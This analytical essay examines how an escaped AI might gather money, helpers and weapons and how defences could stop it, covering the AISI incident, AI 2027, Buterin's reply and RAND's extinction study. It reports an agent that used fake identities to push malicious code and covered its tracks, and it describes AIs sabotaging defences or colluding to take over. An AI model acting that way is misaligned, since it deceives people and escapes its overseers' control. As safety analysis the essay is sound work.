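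The posts drew at least 30,000 applications, but very few people were formally hired. The share of the 12,049 places that had been filled was 0.8% according to one table in the paper, or about 2.4% according to the totals in its text. An agent with money would easily find applicants on such a site, but there is little evidence so far that agents get much done through them.

Agents on the site usually work for a company or a developer rather than independently, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that such hiring still extends the risks of AI agents into the physical world, because an agent gains all the physical abilities of the people it hires, including driving cars and moving objects. An agent could ask for any of these things, but the people it hires can refuse, ask questions or call the police.

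An incident in July 2026 tested that point. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was giving AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. The agent had also left behind accounts with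 instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used those accounts.

The agent hired nobody and earned nothing, so this was only part of the pathway. The setting was also unusual, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agent knew that it was dealing with real people. Unlike in 2023, though, no researcher suggested the false identities or did the typing, and the agent kept going after people turned it down.

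AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but it warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A listener could respond by suggesting any of several technical barriers.

### Four kinds of check

A freelance site could verify the identity of everyone who posts a job, which would stop an AI from hiring anonymously. At present, sites tend to check workers instead. RentAHuman tells customers to look at the verification on a worker's profile, but workers can't tell who is hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site's data labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that had used the software channels.

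As with DNA suppliers, every sizeable site would have to take part. In the United States, sites can largely decide for themselves, and they have reason to hesitate because customers may not want to upload a passport before hiring someone to put up a shelf. An identity check also does little to stop a verified company's agent from exceeding its instructions. It is still useful because it gives the authorities somebody to hold responsible, but only after the agent has acted.

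A site can screen the jobs as well as the people. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting abusive posts and tested them on the posts they had collected. The rules flagged 52 posts, only one of them wrongly. That result is less impressive because the researchers had already sorted the same posts by hand when they wrote the rules. They expect a careful poster to get past the rules by rewording. Still, a site could adopt the rules cheaply to catch careless posters.

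Banks are much further along with identity checks. American law has required them to verify their customers' identities for more than twenty years, and most other countries have similar rules. An AI therefore can't open an ordinary account as itself and needs a real person, a company or a stolen identity. The checks also mean that banks hold a great deal of personal information, and that people without the right documents have trouble getting an account. They cover only money that goes through a bank. The News International reported that RentAHuman paid its workers in cryptocurrency at launch, with "no traditional safeguards in place".

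The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario seek server time above all, and cloud providers sell it. Karnofsky notes in a footnote that customers generally don't have to appear in person to rent it from Amazon. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to find out which customers were foreign, verify their identities, and report those who trained certain large AI models. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later, and President Trump then revoked the 2023 AI order behind the reporting requirement. Unless a final rule takes effect, American cloud companies mostly decide for themselves how closely to check their customers' identities.

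The proposal aimed to keep foreign adversaries from using American computers, and it was poorly suited to stopping an escaped AI. An AI that presented itself as an American customer would have faced the lighter check. The rule would also have applied only in the United States. But few companies anywhere can rent out enough computing power to run millions of copies, so getting the important ones to take part is more realistic than it is with freelance sites. Foreign customers would have borne most of the loss of privacy. Any such rule also creates new collections of identity documents, which thieves can steal and use to pass other checks.

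The remaining idea is to make users prove that they are human. CAPTCHAs are the weak version of this check. Their main flaw is that a machine can pay a person to solve them, as the TaskRabbit episode illustrates. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found prices as low as a dollar per thousand CAPTCHAs solved.

Stronger schemes try to give each person one credential that is hard to fake. The company World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, does this by scanning people's irises, and privacy regulators in several countries have ordered it to stop. No general law requires websites to use such a scheme. It would have been useful against the agent in the British incident, because it is difficult to present a maintainer with invented supporters when each one needs a scan of a different person's irises. But open-source projects have long accepted work from people who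 use pseudonyms, and some of those contributors would leave rather than submit to a scan. The credential also wouldn't stop an agent from paying people to use theirs, and RentAHuman already lists many people for hire.

Supporters of these measures mostly make modest claims for them. Mehta and Deshkumar call their rules a "minimum viable baseline". AISI recommends ordinary computer security and caution about code from strangers, and is also changing its own tests so that they no longer depend on an agent's restraint. Neither suggests that better checks would settle whether people can control advanced AI. Here, at least, the sources don't contain the whack-a-mole problem, though a listener might add it.

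### A test against human adversaries

Nobody has tested platform checks against an AI that was seriously trying to build up money and helpers. The closest comparison is with the skilled computer workers whom North Korea's government sends to earn money from Western firms under false identities. Like the AI in the pathway, they work remotely, can't reveal who they are and need local people to help them. The checks they face are not trivial, since American employers must by law examine new employees' identity documents, and the firms' payments go through banks.

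US prosecutions of the helpers provide some figures. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes the largest of the schemes discussed here. The Justice Department announced two more pairs of sentences in *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) and a May 2026 release with almost the same title.

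| Helpers sentenced | US firms affected | Revenue | Prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | more than 300 | over $17 million | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | more than 100 | over $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince (separate schemes) | nearly 70 | over $1.2 million | 18 months each |

The victims in the Wang case included many Fortune 500 companies and a defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment, from which a member of the scheme took export-controlled data. The conspirators used the identities of at least 80 Americans, and the scheme ran from about 2021 until October 2024. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* describes another case, in which a man received 60 months in prison for selling stolen identities to North Korean workers, who had obtained jobs at 40 US companies.

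So a well-funded remote operator can get past compulsory checks at hundreds of firms and keep doing so for years. It is hard to argue, then, that identification checks would stop an AI of similar skill from getting paid or finding helpers. They would presumably be less effective against a more skilled AI.

The cases cover only workers who got through the checks, not how many applied and were turned away, so nobody can use them to calculate a failure rate or show that the checks are useless. They also give some idea of what getting through costs. According to the Justice Department, the six American helpers in the Wang scheme received nearly $700,000, about 14% of the revenue. Knoot received $15,100 from a scheme that took in more than $250,000, which is about 6%. To look like American residents, the workers therefore had to give up part of the revenue and trust strangers who could give them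 away.

The tax can be very low, however. In another Justice Department case, firms paid about $1.28 million in salaries, while two of the helpers earned at least $3,450 and $4,500. Knoot's scheme cost companies over $500,000 in audits and repairs, about twice what the workers had earned.

Investigators caught many of the people involved. The Justice Department says eight American helpers were sentenced in five months, and the FBI has seized websites, bank accounts and more than 70 laptops and other devices. But the three rows of the table add up to only about $23 million over several years, while US agencies estimated in 2022 that North Korea's remote workers bring in hundreds of millions of dollars every year. Most of that money probably came from workers outside these cases.

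The comparison between North Korea's workers and an escaped AI is imperfect, because each has advantages the other lacks. The workers are real people who can answer an unexpected video call, and they have a state behind them, whereas the AI might start with no money and nobody to vouch for it. But an AI could apply for thousands of jobs at once, and would not need sleep or pay.

Punishment also deters some participants in a scheme more than others. Eight of the defendants in the Wang case are still at large, and the threat of an American prison presumably does little to deter someone in Pyongyang. It would not deter an AI at all. The helpers who went to prison were within reach of the law, and an AI's helpers would be too. Long sentences may therefore discourage people from knowingly renting out their names and homes to an AI. They would do much less to deter workers who did not know their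 employer was an AI, and workers on RentAHuman would have had no reliable way to find out.

How soon a scheme is discovered also matters. The FBI searched eight locations in October 2024, about three years after the Wang scheme began. Late discovery still helps a lot against North Korea, because the scheme is a steady source of income and ending it stops the payments. An AI that needed money for only a few weeks, to reach servers that nobody could switch off, would have finished with its helpers long before a search that late. But an AI that needed years to build up its resources would run the same risk of discovery as the Wangs did.

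## The bioweapon ending of AI 2027 and Vitalik Buterin's defences

DNA screening and platform checks would act early, while an AI was still gathering supplies, money and helpers. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, the AI starts killing people only after it has nearly everything else.

The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps using its best AI after its own safety researchers find signs that the system is working against them. The AI designs a successor that serves the AI's aims instead of the company's, and the successor becomes a trusted adviser to most of the government. In 2029 it makes a secret bargain with China's leading AI, whose goals also conflict with people's. The two design a replacement for themselves, Consensus-1, whose robots and factories spread across the planet. In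 mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that the remaining humans are in the way. It kills nearly all of them with engineered diseases that have spread unnoticed, and drones hunt down the survivors.

The diseases take up only a few lines of AI 2027, a very long story, and by then people have already lost control. They probably last had a plausible chance of keeping it in December 2027, two and a half years before the attack.

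Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare their task to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. They still named a pathway because they think the project would have lost much of its value if they had only asserted that the AI would find a way to win. They say they aren't particularly attached to this version, and they promised prizes for the best alternatives.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, replied three months later in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). Most critics had disputed the scenario's dates. Buterin also expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027, but he sets aside that debate and the question of whether superintelligence would be dangerous by default. For the sake of argument, he accepts the story up to the killing and asks whether it would work.

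Buterin objects that the AI in the scenario acquires godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put lamps, sensors and filters in our buildings.

### Stopping the diseases

DNA screening tries to stop people from making a pathogen. Buterin's defences would work after somebody had released one:

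- *Cleaner air.* Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps would remove or kill germs before people breathed them in.
- *Faster detection.* Sensors would tell people within hours that they were infected, and would pick up new viruses in the environment, including ones that nobody had seen before.
- *Stronger immunity.* New treatments would prepare the immune system for natural and engineered diseases, and communities could make them locally.

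Buterin estimates that together these defences would cut the R0 of airborne diseases by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20. R0 is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if each case leads, on average, to fewer than one new case. Buterin roughly attributes a 4x cut to cleaner air, 3x to infected people learning immediately that they need to quarantine, and 1.5x to a simple boost to the immune system in the airways. Multiplied together, these give 18x.

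According to Buterin, this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. He gives no R0 for measles, but 15 is in the middle of the range epidemiologists usually quote, and 15 ÷ 18 is about 0.8, so his claim narrowly holds. At the bottom of his range, a 10x cut, each measles case would still lead to 1.5 more.

These figures assume that everybody adopts everything. Suppose instead that each measure reaches only half of the places or people that need it, and take a simple average. Cleaner air then leaves half of transmission unchanged and reduces the other half to a quarter. That leaves 62.5% of the original transmission, which is a cut of only 1.6x. The same sum for the other measures gives the following:

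| | Full adoption | Half adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 4x | 1.6x |
| Early quarantine | 3x | 1.5x |
| Immune support | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| All three together | 18x | 2.9x |
| New cases per measles case | 0.8 | 5.2 |

The half-adoption column is an illustration, not Buterin's own calculation, and real epidemics don't average so neatly. But it shows how much his result depends on near-universal coverage. On the same assumptions, each measure would have to reach about 97% of its targets to stop measles. A less contagious disease that started at 3 new cases per case, roughly like the original strain of COVID-19, would barely grow at half adoption. But an AI that could design its own disease would presumably not choose one that was easy to contain. If the disease evaded the tests, for example, early quarantine would lose its 3x reduction, and a germ as contagious as measles would spread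 at 2.5 new cases per case even with full adoption of the other two measures.

If each case causes fewer than one new case on average, the attacker's direct infections still happen, but the spread that follows is limited. At 15 ÷ 18 new cases per case, an outbreak ends after about six times as many infections as it began with. If the AI infected a million people at the start, about six million would catch the disease in total. That would be horrific, but it would leave more than 99.9% of humanity uninfected. Buterin similarly thinks an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, but doubts that it would produce the clean annihilation in the story.

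Buterin also thinks a partial defence might be enough to prevent the attack. An AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure would strongly deter it. This fits the story, in which Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it betrays anyone because it wants to be sure of winning. But Consensus-1 also gets stronger while it waits, so better defences might only postpone the attack unless they kept improving too.

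### What exists in 2026

Most of these defences are still at the research stage. Far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs, has the most striking test results of the air-cleaning technologies, and its supporters hope to run it safely in occupied rooms. *Exploring Far-UVC*, a summary of a 266-page report by the organization Blueprint Biosecurity, cites an experiment in which the light cleaned the air as effectively as replacing all of it 184 times an hour. American health authorities recommend at least five air changes an hour. But researchers are still waiting for data on safety and effectiveness in real buildings. Specialists also disagree about what to install first. Damon Binder argues for air filters before far-UVC, and *Contra Binder on Far-UVC and Filtration* disputes his case.

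Buterin has paid for some of the research himself. According to the University of Maryland's *Record-Breaking $9.4M Crypto Gift to Fund Study of Air Disinfection*, his Balvi fund supported work there on germ-killing ultraviolet light. It also gave UC San Diego $15 million to study how germs survive and travel in the air. Both gifts came before his essay. MEXC's *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026) reported in March that a COVID vaccine funded by Balvi was heading for clinical trials in Australia. The vaccine is open-source, which fits his hope for local manufacture, but it protects against a familiar disease, and his argument depends on protection against unfamiliar ones.

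Public monitoring also falls far short of what Buterin describes. BioWatch, the American programme that samples city air for signs of a biological attack, can take 36 hours to produce a result, and its test detects only pathogens chosen in advance. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut funding for the federal agency that develops emergency vaccines and medicines by about a third. Congress instead slightly increased the agency's funding, which is welcome, but that money won't pay for sensors in every building.

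Buterin admits that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in the real world. He is arguing about the world of *AI 2027*, which has far better technology than ours, so the slow progress of 2026 doesn't refute him. But that slow progress does mean his defences are no reason to feel safe today from an engineered pandemic, whether an AI or a person starts it.

### Hacking and persuasion

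A building full of air filters is no use if the AI can switch them off. Buterin recognizes this and gives three preconditions for his defences to work:

1. Local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control all of them. (The authorities could be human or AI.)
2. The AI can't hack every country's or city's defences and disable them immediately.
3. The AI doesn't control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

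On the first, he thinks governments might all come to depend on one contractor, such as the data company Palantir, or might choose locally developed and open-source technology. He spends more time on the other two because he thinks pessimists wrongly treat them as hopeless.

Buterin argues that, in hacking, finding bugs should eventually favour the defender. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder could break into much of the world's software, but developers with similar tools could find the bugs before release. Some flaws would remain, because human intentions are complicated and because companies will keep skimping on security where it doesn't matter much. Buterin thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep us alive. He cites a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, though it comes from a survey he had an AI tool compile, and he acknowledges that computer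 security experts are mostly more pessimistic.

Buterin also has an argument that doesn't depend on the trend. *AI 2027* describes millions of superintelligent AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. If they couldn't write code without serious holes, he says, then superintelligence must be much less powerful than the story assumes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks secure software is impossible, but it doesn't show that we would get secure software, because the AIs able to write it might not want to.

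To defend against AI persuasion, Buterin suggests a less centralized internet and AI assistants that run on people's own devices and act in their users' interests. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from a slightly less superintelligent analyst, which would make the contest fairer. He cites a Taiwanese phone app that checks suspicious messages as an early example. The scenario's timeline is too short to get such help to everyone, so he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

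If Buterin's remedies worked, they would also weaken many attacks that he doesn't discuss, because those attacks share steps such as hacking and persuasion. An AI that planned to attack with drones, for example, would also want to hack the defences and persuade people not to build any. But the remedies depend on other AIs that are nearly as capable as the leading one and that people can trust.

### Who would build the defences?

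The day after Buterin's essay appeared, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it passage by passage. He suspects that reality would be messier than the bioweapon attack in the story, perhaps more like a war, and says that he and his co-authors were under pressure to keep things simple. He also agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy for taking over by force, and that a rival company with a friendly AI could put the countermeasures in place quickly enough.

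This is a large concession, but it depends on a condition that he thinks the world would fail to meet. He expects the leading company to absorb or crush its competitors, as happens in the background of his story. He also expects that making its AI trustworthy would put a company more than three months behind. He fears that a friendly AI six months behind the hostile ones would lose, because the stronger side could sabotage its defences or think of a strategy that it had missed.

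Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied that six months might not matter much. Robots, factories and weapons take years to build in large numbers, and an AI needs them for a takeover just as its opponents need them for defence. The two men seem to have different kinds of delay in mind, one in ideas and the other in hardware. During six months of *AI 2027*, the leading AIs get through a century of their own time, so a follower could be far behind in ideas without being far behind in factories and weapons. A six-month lag is most dangerous if the leading AI can win with a new idea and little new hardware, as it might through a biological attack or a hack.

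Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving an attack from winning a war. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to beat Consensus-1's robot army, which both the American and Chinese economies had been producing at full speed. Buterin partly answers this with his first precondition, in which he imagines a world where no single AI controls all the forces. But he must then explain how that world comes about, and Kokotajlo challenged him to do so by writing his own version of the scenario, up to 2035.

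Abram Demski, who also works on AI safety, made two objections in the same discussion. The first is the familiar one that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any we can think of. The second, which is more specific and I think more damaging, is that people would have to rely on the best AIs to invent the defences, and in the scenario those AIs all belong to one coalition. The AIs could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it.

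Davidson doubted that the AIs could do this without giving themselves away. Suppose OpenBrain's employees want better defences because they don't want to die. They ask the AI for the 50 most promising ideas and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts come up with an excellent idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence of sabotage, and the company can train the AI not to do it again. Kokotajlo expected the evidence to be too ambiguous. The AI could make a show of funding all sorts of defensive projects except the ones that would stop it, and the employees could never agree on whether it was hostile or just had different priorities. After the researcher Lukas Finnveden pressed him, Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI and insisted on defences. Davidson thought it unlikely that a company would go to so much trouble.

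Davidson's test would also be better at catching missing ideas than subtly defective ones. Another commenter suggested that an AI might supply filters that stopped every virus except the one it planned to use. Experts comparing the two lists of ideas would see filters on both and find nothing wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, objected to the general hope that defensive AI will keep ahead of destructive AI. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions encouraged by other AIs before those delusions became a problem. One example can't establish a rule, but slow progress on DNA screening and clean air suggests he is right to doubt that defences will arrive in time.

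### One dominant AI or several

Whether one AI, or one united group of AIs, dominates the rest therefore matters more to the dispute than air filters do. A dominant AI or group can withhold the defences, hack them or overwhelm them. If several AIs of similar strength exist and some are on our side, those AIs can build and run Buterin's defences.

Having many AI companies would not be enough. Demski points out that even hundreds of them would probably train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the AIs might all go wrong in the same way. Suppose each of four companies has a 20% chance of making a trustworthy AI. If their chances are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 20%. (These numbers are invented.)

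Several untrustworthy AIs might also cooperate against us. Finnveden thinks they could agree to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils, which is more or less what the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make a deal with people instead, since one AI that changed sides could expose all the others. Finnveden favours offering such deals but doesn't expect them to work reliably. People might not offer enough, and might not know which AI was telling the truth.

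AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a later scenario with a closer race. Two American companies start only a month behind OpenBrain, and one of them builds an AI that really is on people's side. OpenBrain's hostile AI escapes and joins forces with its Chinese counterpart. The two AIs acquire weapons, including biological ones, but put their chance of taking over at only 10%. Humanity survives because they fail to provoke a world war that would improve their odds, and settle for a deal in which they leave Earth alone and take three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

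This is only a story, and besides changing the number of companies, its author made alignment (getting an AI to want what its makers intend) slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. Kokotajlo found the outcome a bit too optimistic. Still, the story comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, and it suggests that they too think the killing in the original depends heavily on the lack of a friendly rival. AI Futures Project also notes in it that a hostile AI can concentrate on whichever kind of attack is hardest to defend against, which warns Buterin about displacement.

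### What Buterin concluded

Buterin calls his arguments speculative, warns against treating them as near-certainties, and does not claim that lamps and filters solve the AI problem. He still wants to slow down the development of superintelligence, because he thinks its arrival would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He thinks an international treaty on the most advanced computer hardware is probably the best way to do this. He also supports alignment work, with some exceptions, and rules that make AI companies more transparent. He thinks people can make it harder for a leading AI to destroy everyone else, but can't assume that they have done so.

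In a survey reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities at 12% with efforts to reduce the risk, and at more than 20% without them. The survey defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is far short of extinction. The figures are opinions, but these researchers evidently also think that defences can prevent a good deal of harm and still leave a serious risk.

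Buterin differs from many people who worry about AI in his strategy, which supporters call d/acc, for defensive acceleration. Like the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, he would put defensive technology first. He wants to make the world harder to attack instead of relying on one powerful authority to catch every attacker, an approach he calls armouring the sheep rather than hunting down the wolves. He is therefore wary of a common plan in which one well-meaning company or country wins the race and protects everyone else, because if the winner's AI turned out to be hostile, nobody would be left to resist it.

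Kokotajlo shares that worry about a single winner, but he thinks the choice between protecting potential victims and restraining potential attackers depends on the danger. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone armour that makes them unkillable isn't feasible. He puts superintelligence in the same category, arguing that weaker AIs with bad goals may be tolerable but the strongest AIs must be trustworthy. He would pursue this through international control of AI development, which he thinks could work even if attack is generally easier than defence.

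## RAND's test of three pathways to extinction

Buterin examined the ending of one story. In May 2025, two months before he published his reply, three researchers at RAND had examined three ways in which an AI might kill everyone. RAND is an American think tank, perhaps best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. The report is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025). Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, described it for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

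The main defence in this case is already in place: there are more than eight billion people, who live almost everywhere and are good at adapting.

### The hypothesis

Vermeer doubted that AI could drive humanity extinct, and he designed the study so that a single convincing scenario would prove him wrong. His team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity".

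The RAND team tried to work out how an AI could exploit nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change, which people commonly regard as threats to the species, to cause human extinction. Like Karnofsky, they considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilization as success, or even the death of nearly everyone, because the survivors might repopulate the planet.

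The RAND researchers also chose not to work from probabilities. Vermeer mentions that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but he doubts such figures help policymakers.

The wording of the hypothesis gives the sceptic an advantage. A pathway that only a superintelligence could find can't count against the hypothesis, because no human can describe it. The word "conclusively" also means that a serious but uncertain threat doesn't refute it. If the hypothesis survives, that would therefore be less reassuring than it sounds. This is still a reasonable way to organize research, since a government can't do much about a danger that nobody can describe.

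### The three pathways

**Nuclear war.** The team considered several ways AI might cause the use of nuclear weapons. A government might give it a role in launch decisions, or it might deceive the people who make them or break into the systems. But the team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by this route. Even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries possess, Vermeer expects some people to survive. The explosions couldn't reach everybody, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

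This finding depends on the weapons that countries have now. Edward Geist, also at RAND, made a similar judgment at a panel covered by The Debrief, but added that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of extinction if it really wanted to. Other experts are less confident that present arsenals could not cause extinction. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, a commission convened by the medical journal The Lancet says nuclear war has "extinction potential" this century, though the likelihood is low, and stresses that famine would spread far beyond the countries at war.

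**Engineered diseases.** Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, or ten in a town of 100,000. He thinks even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so this disease would not meet the study's standard for extinction.

However, he thinks that nearly 100% lethality is probably achievable, and that an AI could arrange for rapid spread around the world. It would still be difficult to reach the communities that would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. The AI would have to find them after most of the people who run power stations and data centres had died. The authors couldn't determine whether this pathway is a likely extinction risk, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

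**Industrial gases.** Industry can make greenhouse gases that are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the world's annual production of plastic, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people. Vermeer thinks ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. An AI would have to organize the manufacturing of these gases and hide it from international monitors.

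A hotter atmosphere would affect even people on remote islands, who are well protected against infection. The RAND researchers were sceptics looking for a scenario that would prove them wrong, and they call this one "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they find it unclear what part AI would play in it.

### Four things an AI would need

The team concluded that an AI could not carry out any of these plans without four things:

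1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

This list is probably the most useful part of the study. All three pathways require each of the four capabilities, so an AI that lacked any one of them would fail at every plan the team examined. A government could monitor whether the danger was growing by watching for these capabilities, without guessing which weapon the AI would choose. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

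But the list fits an AI that attacks while people are still in charge. An AI that already ran the world's factories would have nobody to hide from and might not need extinction as an objective. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) retells Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible, which eventually turns the whole planet into paper clip factories. People die in that story because they are in the way. Vermeer insists that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, which is convincing for a secret chemical programme in a world with inspectors, but less so if the AI has replaced the inspectors.

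### How "very hard" became "probably won't"

The team reached a different conclusion about each of the three pathways, and only one of those conclusions was reassuring. A reader could easily miss this in Vermeer's accurate summary of the results, that killing every human would be "very hard" for an AI but not quite impossible.

Something "very hard" is also not necessarily unlikely, because its likelihood depends on who attempts it and how much they want it. Going to the Moon is very hard, for example, but twelve people have walked on it.

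News outlets simplified the study further. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* ran under the headline that AI "probably won't kill us all" and attributed to Vermeer the view that extinction was "highly unlikely". His article gives no such estimate. The summary also treats climate change as a single topic, so the scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis appears among the reassuring ones:

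| Pathway | Verdict in the RAND report | ConsumerAffairs' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Unlikely route |
| Engineered diseases | Cannot rule it out | A bigger threat |
| Climate change | A true extinction threat if someone mass-produces powerful gases; AI's part in it unclear | Unlikely route |

The ConsumerAffairs headline is close to an example of the whack-a-mole problem. Three researchers found serious obstacles on three pathways, but the headline told readers that AI in general probably won't kill them. ConsumerAffairs also repeats the advice to take the risks seriously, so it doesn't treat the question as settled.

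Other retellings had different faults. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the study "wargames" and "simulations", which makes an argument about scenarios sound like an experiment. It does quote the study's verdicts at length, including the uncomfortable ones. More than a year later, the Los Angeles Times reported that strict safeguards at present prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, and that this could change if governments give AI a part in the decision. That report concerns whether an AI could start a nuclear war, whereas Vermeer's main reassurance was that people would survive one. The article also leaves out the gases and the overall verdict.

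### What RAND recommended

Vermeer recommends one measure for each pathway: reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. He doesn't claim that these measures would make AI safe, and he also wants investment in AI safety research, which isn't specific to any pathway. He points out that humans could destroy themselves without AI, so the measures would be worth taking even if AI turned out to be harmless.

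His argument against halting AI development is weaker. He writes that shutting it all down makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI, and that they shouldn't give those up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". But someone can care a great deal about the benefits and still think the danger is large enough to wait. Buterin, for example, wants cures for ageing but would rather superintelligence arrived later. Whether to wait depends on how large the general risk is. Few people would give up better medicine to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but many would to avoid a one-in-ten chance. The RAND study doesn't estimate that chance or claim to, so its findings about three pathways can't settle whether waiting is worth it.

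In the same month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, reached the opposite conclusion in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They judged that every course they considered carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, except building the means to halt dangerous AI work and being ready to use them. They start from the belief that the present course is very likely to end badly. The two groups disagree about the general risk, so a finding about nuclear winter would not bring them much closer.

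### "Name another one"

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that studies threats to human survival, published a reply the following month. Its first objection is that nothing confines an AI to three fields. In its view, the authors tried to predict how something much smarter than themselves would think and act.

The Observatory isn't entirely fair to the study. It quotes Vermeer's summary without the words "not completely out of the realm of possibility" and then calls the summary vastly overconfident. It describes RAND's approach as "wait and see", though Vermeer asks for action on weapons, chemicals, pandemics and AI safety. But it credits the report with being more nuanced than the article, and the Observatory's main point doesn't depend on these details.

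A reader answered that even a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools, and asked whether the first step shouldn't be to name a strategy the RAND team had missed. This is a fair request under the study's rules, because one good counterexample would refute the hypothesis. The Observatory had already suggested that an AI could steal money and hire people, or manipulate what people believe so that they don't resist. The reply in the comments was that an AI in control of a population could order some people to kill the others, or have a small group make weapons under a pretext.

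The exchange then starts again. RAND could add this as a fourth pathway and look for obstacles, and it might well find some, such as soldiers refusing orders or weapons makers asking questions. If the team concluded that the fourth pathway was also very hard, the Observatory could repeat its first objection about four pathways instead of three, and the reader could ask for a fifth.

The reader is right that an AI would have to obey the laws of physics and use tools that exist or that it could build, but the possible pathways can be limited without anyone having a complete list of them. The Observatory is right that the three pathways are not the only ones, though this alone gives a doubtful reader no reason to think the others are easier. Someone who did know of an easy pathway would have good reason not to publish it, which is Nielsen's paradox again.

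### Rotterdam

The Observatory's second objection is more useful because it doesn't require another pathway. People who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or one in every 7,800 of the country's inhabitants. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people. An attack that killed that many could succeed by the Observatory's standard, whereas one that killed 99.99% of humanity would still fail by RAND's.

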